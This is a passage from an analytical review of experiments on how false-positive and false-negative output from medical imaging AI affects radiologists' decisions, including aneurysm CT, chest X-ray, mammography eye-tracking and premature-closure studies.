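In the aneurysm study mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much a false mark raised readers' suspicion and which test they then wanted. The nine readers were three trainees with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists, and three qualified neuroradiologists.

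They read 20 scans from a practice in Munich that routinely used the commercial software. In ten scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure: a bend in an artery, a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins, or a very small branch. In the other ten, it had marked only real aneurysms. Everyone read every scan twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. They rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present" and recommended an MRI scan, an angiogram or no follow-up.

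The ratings and MRI recommendations in the table concern the ten falsely marked structures, so each group made 30 judgements without AI and 30 with it. Sensitivity and specificity cover all the scans.

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" | MRI recommended | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
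| Neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

Without the tool's marks, the trainees were certain that 63.3% of the harmless structures were not aneurysms. With the marks, that fell to 23.3%, and they recommended more than twice as many MRI scans. The neuroradiologists showed no such change. The number of angiograms, which are riskier than MRI scans, did not rise in any group.

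The same marks greatly helped the trainees find real aneurysms. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Those averages do not show the software's drawbacks. The trainees' fall in specificity was not statistically significant, but the changes in their suspicion, recommendations and sensitivity were.

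Most of the increases in suspicion came in arteries that readers had rated as certainly clear without the AI. This resembles what Kovach and colleagues found among lay people, who changed their judgments most when a recommendation contradicted a strong opinion. But most ratings started at the bottom of the scale, so most increases would probably have started there anyway.

Aneurysms were far more common in the experiment than in ordinary practice, which makes the trade-off between finding aneurysms and recommending extra MRI scans look better than it would be in a clinic. Kim and colleagues consider a tool with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, used where 2% of people have an aneurysm. Per 1,000 scans, it would flag 18 people with an aneurysm and 162 without, so about one flag in ten would be correct. (The paper gives 11.3%, which is the ratio of correct flags to false ones.) If trainees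 reacted to these flags as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more MRI scans.

That estimate is rough and may be too pessimistic. The researchers found the false marks by searching old radiology reports, so they may have picked ones that a radiologist had thought worth mentioning, which would be more convincing than most. The trainees had also seen only correct marks in the study's five opening examples, and they would probably trust the marks less after a few weeks in which nine in ten were false. The study had only three readers at each level of experience, and for 19 of the 20 scans, the right answer was what two experts had agreed on without an angiogram to confirm it.

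### Chest X-rays with a sham AI

An earlier experiment tested both false positives and false negatives. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and to decide each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

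In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud. They believed the verdicts came from AI programs under evaluation, but a chest radiologist on the research team had chosen them. The verdicts were correct for 78 patients, false positives for eight healthy patients, and false negatives for four patients with cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the study's purpose, leaving five.

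In each of the three sessions, the experimenter told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's verdict was "Abnormal". The table shows the radiologists' errors on the 12 patients for whom the AI's verdict was wrong.

| Session | Healthy patients sent for CT | Cancer patients not sent for CT |
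|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong verdicts from the tool led the radiologists to order CT scans for more healthy patients and fewer patients with cancer. Correct verdicts on the other 78 X-rays made the radiologists more accurate.

The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. Five radiologists and eight patients make 40 readings, so the gap between 86.0% and 80.5% amounts to about two decisions. The difference between kept and deleted results was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. The box significantly reduced missed cancers but not false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the suspicious images left the radiologists with more energy to search the others. But the session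 without AI always came first and the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times. Only the order of the two middle sessions varied between radiologists.

The false-alarm rate without AI is also strangely high at 51.4% (confidence interval 19% to 82%), meaning that the radiologists wanted a CT scan for about half of these healthy patients. The instructions probably encouraged caution, since the radiologists had been told that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75 and that the set contained more disease than usual. They also had no patient histories and only a frontal view. The researchers argue that the true effect is probably larger in practice because they chose cases that radiologists were likely to get right. That reasoning fits the four cancers, but it hardly applies to the eight healthy patients, given how often the radiologists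 misread them without AI.

An undecided radiologist could reasonably follow the sham AI's verdict. The AI's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 82%, so "Abnormal" had a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the verdict was independent evidence, a radiologist who began with a 50% probability of an abnormality should have raised it to about 84% and ordered the scan. The extra errors alone are therefore not evidence of automation bias.

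### Ordering a test for a flag one doesn't believe

Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists whether the AI's result would be kept or deleted, to test a motive separate from belief. A radiologist who is nearly sure that a flag is false may still order a follow-up test, because if they dismiss the flag and the patient turns out to have the disease, there will be a record that the AI found it. The burden of an unnecessary scan falls mostly on the patient and whoever pays for it, and very little on the radiologist. Warning radiologists about automation bias would not stop this defensive follow-up, because they have judged the flag correctly.

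The fear of liability has some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury experiment in which the radiologist's defence was weaker when an AI had found what the radiologist missed. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said the doctors who order scans become uneasy when they hear about an AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with it has to justify the disagreement. The neuroradiologists resisted the false marks in an experiment where they could not be sued, but their results may not carry over to practice, where some of the more experienced readers said they might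 act differently.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely in the United States and had a commercial tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. Of these, 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. Some worried about results that arrived after they had signed their report, and one wrote, "It could potentially 'frame' me."

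A decision can also change while the diagnosis stays the same. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast imaging trainees saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had put the finding in the correct category of suspicion, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The opposite, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%. Nobody could have sued these trainees either, so fear of a lawsuit is not the only reason people act on an estimate that conflicts with their own reading. The trainees may have treated the estimate as evidence about the patient that the image couldn't provide.

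Milch and colleagues warned that breast screening recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall every woman the AI put at intermediate risk (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). In their study, radiologists recalled 7.2% of women for further tests, while the AI put 14.0% at elevated risk and 41.8% at intermediate or elevated risk (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

There is little sign of anything on that scale so far. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests fear of liability as one possible reason why radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's positive findings of blood clots in the lung. But they diagnosed clots on almost the same share of scans before the software arrived (10.1%) as afterwards (10.3%), so there is no indication that they were turning many false flags into diagnoses. The radiologists whom Steel and colleagues interviewed in Glasgow had worried about liability beforehand,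 but within months they were comfortable overriding the software. They work under a different legal system from the American radiologists, which may explain part of the contrast. None of these studies counted the tests that radiologists ordered only to protect themselves.

### Learning to dismiss flags

Repeated false alarms can also have the opposite effect, by teaching readers that a flag is usually wrong. This is a natural lesson to learn, because most flags on scans that a reader considers normal can be false. If a radiologist is as accurate as the tool that flags 18 diseased and 98 healthy patients in 1,000, but makes independent errors, the radiologist will already have found about 16 of the 18. About 90 flags will fall on scans that the radiologist considers normal, and only two of those flags will be right.

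In this example, a radiologist who disagrees with a flag is therefore right 98% of the time (88 of 90 flags). But the other two flags mark the only additional cases of disease that the tool can help to find. To benefit from the tool, the radiologist has to take all 90 flags seriously to find those two cases, without sending the other 88 patients for tests.

The radiologists in the brain-bleed survey seem to have learned this lesson. Half of them trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it didn't. Only 18.5% considered false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable, and a third said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Del Gaizo and colleagues recorded opinions, not readings, so we can't know from their survey how often the radiologists dismissed a correct flag. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of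 artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts the positive predictive value of such tools at 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients. At that rate, at least half of the alerts are correct, so dismissing all of them would be a serious mistake.

Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* said that users faced with too many alarms deliberately ignore them or can no longer keep up. They were describing alerts from all hospital software, so staff already overloaded by other systems may ignore or miss flags from a diagnostic tool that rarely raises false alarms.

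Dismissing a flag after looking at it is usually right and can be quick. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, a review of methods for finding growths in the bowel, includes a study in which detection software raised an average of 27.3 false alerts per examination. More than half were folds in the bowel wall, which a doctor can recognise at a glance. If a growth is ambiguous, though, the doctor may remove it on the spot. In an Australian study from the same review, 27% of the polyps removed with the software were non-neoplastic (not the kind of abnormal growth that can become cancer), compared with 16.6% in an earlier group without it. A study that used the software while filling the bowel with water found no such difference.

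False flags may even make readers more careful. In a study by Taib and colleagues, breast-screening readers' specificity rose on falsely flagged mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which the number of readers who marked a harmless area fell from six of ten to two.

False positives take time even when clinicians correctly dismiss them. A Glasgow radiologist who reads about 1,500 chest X-rays a week estimated that checking the software's flags, more than 90% of them insignificant, might reduce that number to 1,400.

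The more serious risk is that readers will dismiss a true flag. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial, provides some evidence that this happens. Readers said they rapidly dismissed most of the AI's false positives, but some patients whose flags they had dismissed were later diagnosed with cancer. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error. The others may not have been errors, because the AI can flag a patient who has cancer for an unrelated reason, and a cancer found months later may not have been visible on the first image.

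In Goldsmith-Pinkham's data on lung clots, some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected a positive AI finding. In 30.8% of these cases, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second scan. Some of these clots may have been there the first time, while others could have formed in between. Very few patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably chose the ones they were still worried about, so the figure can't be applied to rejected flags in general.

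The software in that hospital system also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's picture of the suspected clot before signing their report. Radiologists who did this least often, for about 8% of alerts, rejected 19% of the AI's positive findings. So did those who did it most often, for about 45% of alerts, while radiologists in between rejected as few as 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that the first group were bypassing the alerts and the second were examining them and finding reasons to disagree. If so, a hospital that tracks only how often radiologists reject the AI's findings cannot tell which radiologists are checking them.

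## False negatives: when the tool flags nothing

A radiologist who dismisses a flag has at least looked at the flagged area and made a decision about it. When an aid misses a cancer, the radiologist may conclude from the lack of a flag that the image is normal.

The radiologist can then miss the cancer in two ways. They may search less thoroughly, stopping sooner or concentrating on what the aid has marked elsewhere, and never look at the cancer. Or they may notice something doubtful, see that the aid has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. A warning to search the whole image might prevent the first mistake but not the second, because the radiologist has already seen the finding.

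Both mistakes also happen without computers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews of interval cancers, which appear between two rounds of screening. In those reviews, 16% to 27% of the cancers had shown some visible sign on the earlier mammogram, which readers had either overlooked or noticed and dismissed.

A radiologist can reasonably be somewhat reassured when the aid marks nothing. An aid with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity leaves 10% of diseased cases and 90% of healthy ones unmarked, so the lack of a mark has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A radiologist who puts the chance of a tumour at 50% should then lower it to 10%, provided that the aid's evidence is independent of the radiologist's own. But aids tend to miss the faint tumours that people also find hard to see. Suppose the aid marks only 40% of faint shadows that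 are tumours and 10% of those that are harmless. The likelihood ratio for an unmarked faint shadow is then 2/3, and the chance of a tumour falls only from 50% to 40%. A radiologist who relies on the aid's overall accuracy will therefore be far too reassured about the findings the aid is worst at detecting.

### An early warning from breast screening

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, came across the problem while studying R2 ImageChecker, an older program. A British trial had found that the program neither helped nor harmed readers on average, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. To study more of these misses, the researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 with cancer. Of the 30 cancers, the program had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong place in 11, and marked nothing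 in 9.

Twenty screening readers from the trial read these cases with the program's marks. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. To check whether harder cases explained the difference, the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

The table shows the percentage of women each group recalled. The last column is a rough estimate of the percentage that readers with the aid would have recalled if they had judged the images exactly as the others did but had needed to be more suspicious before recalling anyone. The estimate assumes that readers' suspicion follows a bell curve in each row, and uses the bottom row to work out how much more suspicious they needed to be.

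| Cases | Recalled without aid | Recalled with aid | Expected from general reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% | 82% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | 51% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% | 32% |
| Healthy, marked | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 12% | 6% | (baseline) |

The readers with the aid recalled fewer women in every category, even women whose cancers the program had marked correctly. These readers may have been less inclined to recall women in general, since the study did not assign readers to the two groups at random. A general reluctance to recall would explain the difference in every row to within two points, except for the unmarked cancers, where it explains 14 of the 25 points. The other 11 points are the best evidence that the missing marks misled readers, though they come from only nine cancers.

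Six experienced readers later examined all 30 cancers knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. With these six excluded, the figures for unmarked cancers were still 33% with the aid and 54% without it. For two of the six, every reader with the aid had judged the mammogram normal, but without the aid, six readers had recalled one of the women and four had recalled the other. If those two cancers were invisible, the readers must have recalled the women because of something else on the image.

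The readers with the aid had good reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. In the trial, the program had marked most healthy cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, but only one or two of the roughly ten unmarked cases in each set had cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the program would miss more cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

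Alberdi and colleagues thought that readers had probably cut some searches short and reinterpreted some findings they had already noticed. The instructions give some support to the second explanation, because readers were supposed to examine the films in the normal way before they looked at the program's marks. The earlier trial also supports it, because readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the program tended to move towards not recalling her when they saw the case with it. The designers meant the program to help readers find suspicious areas, but readers seem to have used it to decide whether those areas mattered.

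### Modern software and an eye tracker

Taib and colleagues tested the same problem with current software, made by the company Lunit, and recorded where the readers looked. Ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with it. The set included 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, 14 cancers it had missed, 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked, and six healthy women it had left unmarked.

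For the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). For the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Both changes were statistically significant.

Specificity rose, but if the readers were simply following the AI, they should have recalled more of the falsely marked women. A general shift towards recalling fewer women would explain both the rise in specificity and the fall in sensitivity. Readers recalled 79% of the falsely marked women at first and 61% later. The bell-curve calculation suggests that an equal shift would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. That would account for 20 of the 32 points by which sensitivity fell, and the other 12 may be due to the missing marks.

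The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would be a better test of whether readers were following the AI. If readers also recalled fewer of those women, they had become more reluctant to recall overall. If they recalled more, the AI was influencing them both when it marked a cancer and when it missed one. The abstract gives no figure for these cancers. Because every reader saw the cases with AI second, any overall reluctance could have come from the AI, from practice, or from readers expecting fewer cancers the second time.

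Some of the AI's false marks may also have reassured readers. The software gave each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring at least 10. AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammogram with marks of 35, 35 and 10. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which fewer readers marked a harmless area with AI than without it. In a Swedish experiment with Lunit's software, only scores of 40 or more counted as positive, a threshold that matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist. A reader already worried about a shadow could reasonably worry less on seeing a score of 35. If many of the false marks had low scores, readers could have been following the AI in both groups of cases.

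A general shift in how readily readers call a case abnormal can't explain every experiment. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, the sham AI's wrong verdicts increased both missed cancers and false alarms.

Eye movements changed little. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without marks, the difference is less than one fixation.

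Accounts of the study disagree about which cases showed a second result, a fall in the length of each fixation from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers, but the abstract reports it for the healthy women with false marks, as does a passage from the paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. In that passage, the researchers describe "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks and say that readers' fixations did not change when the AI was right.

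Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" by which readers missed more cancers, and that readers looked less often and for less time at the cases with cancer. The data don't fully support this. Only the lower rate of fixations clearly applies to the missed cancers, and a rate can't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. Some readers may have looked at it and decided not to recall the woman. The study also used only one company's software, and its readers had little experience working with AI.

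### Where radiologists look when the AI is right

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) found clearer changes in gaze, but AI made the radiologists in their experiment more accurate. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms (half of them with cancer) both with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
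|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. It improved significantly, as did the time spent on the cancer, and coverage fell significantly. The other differences could be due to chance, although the rise in sensitivity was nearly significant.

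The radiologists therefore covered about a seventh less of the breast and spent the time on suspicious regions instead. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it was when the AI had marked the right place. But the same behaviour would make a radiologist less likely to look at a cancer the AI had not marked. The averages do not show how often that happened, because they combine the cancers the AI detected with any it missed.

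Gommers said in a Radiological Society of North America news report, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, that low scores had probably reassured radiologists and helped them read normal cases faster. Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on wrong output could lead radiologists to miss cancers, but considered the risk relatively low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

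On chest X-rays, marks seem to have had a different effect. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2025), Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The marks were boxes that the researchers drew by hand or took from existing annotations, but they told the readers that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When a box correctly marked the lesion, the readers looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes. But the readers also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

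This may not contradict the mammography result. The session with boxes always came first, so the readers may have been slower and more thorough because the task was new. The eye-tracking analysis also covered only images with a correct box, so it does not show how radiologists searched when the aid had missed a lesion.

The aid drew no box on 12 X-rays with a lesion. One radiologist found eight of these lesions without the aid but only two with it, while the other two went from seven to eight and from five to seven. The first radiologist was also much faster than the others, spending a median of about five seconds on correctly marked images, compared with their 13 to 15, and covering about half the lung area.

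That radiologist called nearly every unmarked image healthy. The radiologist was right about 47 of the 48 unmarked X-rays without a lesion, compared with 31 without the aid. Across all 60 unmarked images, the radiologist's correct answers rose from 39 to 49, but the radiologist also missed six more lesions. Treating an unmarked image as normal can improve a reader's overall accuracy while making the most dangerous errors more common. Averaging the results of the three radiologists would also have hidden most of the problem, because only one of them behaved this way.

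### Findings noticed and then dismissed

The Swedish experiment with Lunit's software shows what kinds of findings readers dismiss. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists, including two of the researchers, read them as a screening service would. Two radiologists read each case separately, and if either was suspicious, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They did this without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

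After discussion, the radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they detected 16 additional cancers but missed 39 that they had previously caught. They also recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124, and the average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

Nearly all the changes in the individual readings were from suspicious to normal. The first reader (a role two radiologists shared) changed 66 cases to normal and two to suspicious. The second reader changed 102 to normal and four to suspicious. Most of the women they cleared did not have cancer, but 25 of the first reader's 66 and 32 of the second reader's 102 did.

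Readers' decisions with AI depended heavily on how suspicious they had been without it. Readers rated each case from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). With AI, the first reader cleared 64 of the 215 cases they had flagged with a rating of 3, but only two of the 106 they had rated 4 or 5. We would expect this if readers used the AI to settle doubtful findings, but it isn't proof. A doubtful finding is also easier to overlook on a second reading, and the researchers did not track the readers' eye movements.

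The type of abnormality also affected how often the first reader dismissed a suspicion and how often doing so was wrong. The reader cleared 29 of 100 cases with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern, and 23 of those 29 women were healthy. The reader cleared only eight of 100 cases with calcium deposits, but five of those eight women had cancer.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that are both called automation bias. In one, the reader makes more mistakes of every kind by following wrong output. In the other, the reader's balance of sensitivity and specificity shifts towards the AI's, so one kind of mistake becomes more common and the other less common. Their results fit the second. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, and readers moved closer to both figures when they used it. The researchers think this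 shift could be useful if a screening programme chose the AI's settings with it in mind, for example to make radiologists more consistent with one another.

### Why people miss rare cancers

The balance between the two kinds of mistake also depends on how much disease readers expect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. People watching for rare, brief events miss many of them, but a radiologist can look at a mammogram for as long as they want, so it was not obvious that rarity would matter in screening.

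Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, half of which had cancer, in one laboratory sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

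The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, everyone knew it was an experiment and that no patient would be affected. Evans and colleagues point out that they could not have raised the rate to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing. They also argue that a lack of motivation in the laboratory would have led the radiologists to miss more cancers there, not fewer.

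They describe two ways rarity causes misses. People stop searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before calling something a cancer. Demanding stronger evidence is often sensible, because when few women have the disease, the same shadow is less likely to be cancer, just as a flag from the tool is less likely to be right.

When an aid works well, cancer is even rarer among the images it leaves unmarked. With the French AI described earlier, only about one in 700 women whose images are unmarked has cancer. Even a radiologist who never thinks about the aid's reliability may learn from experience that unmarked images are almost always normal.

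Expectations also make the experiments with enriched test sets harder to interpret. Without AI, the Swedish radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. Other radiologists who had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening years earlier had recalled 61% and 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the original radiologists also had biopsy histories and knew about any symptoms. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers in their experiment gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women.

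The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so its output would have pulled the radiologists back towards normal practice. Part of the fall in sensitivity in such experiments may therefore be a return to their usual caution about recalling women. In a clinic, radiologists already recall few women, so AI has less room to lower the recall rate, but they may have stopped expecting the AI to make mistakes.

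### Sorting cases into low-risk and high-risk lists

Some screening services use AI to sort mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, so radiologists know which list is likely to contain more cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues predict that radiologists will become more sensitive and less specific on a high-risk list, and less sensitive and more specific on a low-risk one. Their experiment did not test this directly, since the readers had a single unsorted list.

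A cancer on the low-risk list is at a disadvantage because the AI has already failed to recognise it and the radiologist expects to find nothing. A low-risk label may also be worse than no mark at all. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 volunteers without medical expertise to look for simulated cancers in mammograms, 10% of which had one. A message next to the image warned of cancer in two-thirds of the cases that had one and a third of those that did not. On the other images, about half of the volunteers saw no message, and the rest saw a statement that cancer was absent or unlikely. Volunteers relied too much on the messages in every version, but they missed fewer cancers when messages appeared only as warnings and were definite ("Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely"). Placing a mammogram on a low-risk list is closer to stating that cancer is absent or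 unlikely than to showing no message.

That list would contain few cancers, however. If the French AI sorted 10,000 women by whether it had marked anything, the low-risk list would contain ten of the 60 cancers. If radiologists missed 30% of those ten instead of 12%, the difference that Evans and colleagues found, they would miss about two more cancers. If their miss rate on the high-risk list fell from 30% to 12%, they would catch nine more of its 50 cancers.

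It is doubtful that radiologists would become that much more alert on the high-risk list, because cancer would still be rare there. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the hospital experiment, makes this point in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of women have cancer and AI removes half of the exams, the rate among the rest rises to only 0.8%. Wolfe wonders whether radiologists would still behave as though the rate were much higher, because they know AI selected these exams.

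The best evidence on the overall effect comes from a randomised trial of 105,915 women, described by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The rate of invasive interval cancers was 16% lower when AI sorted the mammograms than when two radiologists read them all without it.

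## Premature closure: when an early suggestion ends the search

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram knows what disease to look for, but a general practitioner whose patient has stomach pain first has to think of the diseases that could cause it. General practitioners are unlikely to test for a disease they haven't thought of.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that physicians form one or a few hypotheses within seconds of starting a consultation. Those hypotheses then guide which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Ideally, physicians revise how likely each disease is with each new finding, and stop when one explanation is sufficiently more likely than the rest. Premature closure means stopping before that point.

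*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) includes a fictional patient whose abdominal pain is caused by ovarian cancer. Irritable bowel syndrome is more common and explains some of the symptoms. Suppose a doctor thinks of irritable bowel first and asks about stress and bowel habits. The doctor understands every answer correctly, but because the answers fit irritable bowel, the doctor stops without feeling for a mass, the finding that would separate the two diseases.

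A suggestion from an aid may remind the doctor of ovarian cancer, or it may offer irritable bowel syndrome and make further questions seem unnecessary. An anchored doctor, by contrast, could order every appropriate test and still reach a conclusion too close to the first suggestion. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor.

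### A misleading clue, early or late

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from indirect signs, such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it by timing 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates as they read 12 written cases. Some versions of each case contained a conspicuous detail that pointed to the wrong disease.

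In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen has cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. He drinks heavily, his liver has an irregular surface and his blood tests are abnormal. But he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student who focuses on the operation may conclude the cancer has come back.

Each student diagnosed four cases without a misleading clue, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded the time spent on each. Students should read the case faster if an early clue ends the search, and more slowly if it makes them weigh two diagnoses against each other.

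| Misleading clue | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers naming a disease the clue suggested | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 s |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 s |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 s |

The clue reduced accuracy in both positions. Only the early clue significantly reduced reading time compared with no clue, and students read both the history and the physical examination faster. The reduction was small, about eight seconds for a 150-word case.

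The experiment provides only limited evidence that the timing of a clue matters. The difference in accuracy between early and late clues was not statistically significant, and students named the disease the clue suggested almost equally often in both conditions. Reading time with a late clue was halfway between the times in the other two conditions, but Al Essa and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of reading times for early and late clues, so the experiment hasn't established that an early clue shortens reading more than a late one.

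The researchers may also have encouraged the behaviour they wanted to measure. In the instructions, they asked students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible without losing accuracy, and remember that "the first impression is often correct". The students found the cases very hard, scoring only 0.27 even without a misleading clue. Al Essa and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to such clues, and cite their earlier work in which doctors who knew how to tell similar diseases apart were not misled.

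The clue was also a true fact from the patient's medical history, so doctors couldn't reject it as a mistake the way they can reject a program's suggestion. The experiment therefore concerns early information in general and doesn't show how doctors respond to an early suggestion from a machine.

### What Bayes' rule predicts

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) doubts that the students' mistakes show bias. To the student, the clue is one more piece of information about the patient, and a sensible reasoner would revise the diagnosis to take account of it. Norman argues that a computer applying Bayes' rule would also move towards the misleading diagnosis. Zwaan and colleagues made a similar objection to the trial of wrong AI advice described earlier.

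To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other findings in the lawyer's case favour cirrhosis over cancer in the liver by 4 to 1, and a past cancer is eight times as common in patients with cancer in the liver as in those with cirrhosis. The past cancer changes the odds to 4 to 8, so the probability of cirrhosis falls from 80% to 33%. A perfect reasoner would now choose cancer. That would be right for most patients with these findings, but it is wrong here because the researchers picked a patient whose past cancer had nothing to do with his pain.

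The order of the findings doesn't affect this calculation, because it multiplies the same numbers either way. Bayes' rule can therefore explain why the clue lowered accuracy, but not why it would lower it more at the beginning than at the end. Norman accepts this and points out that the difference between early and late was small. It could be due to chance, so the accuracy scores alone give little reason to reject his explanation.

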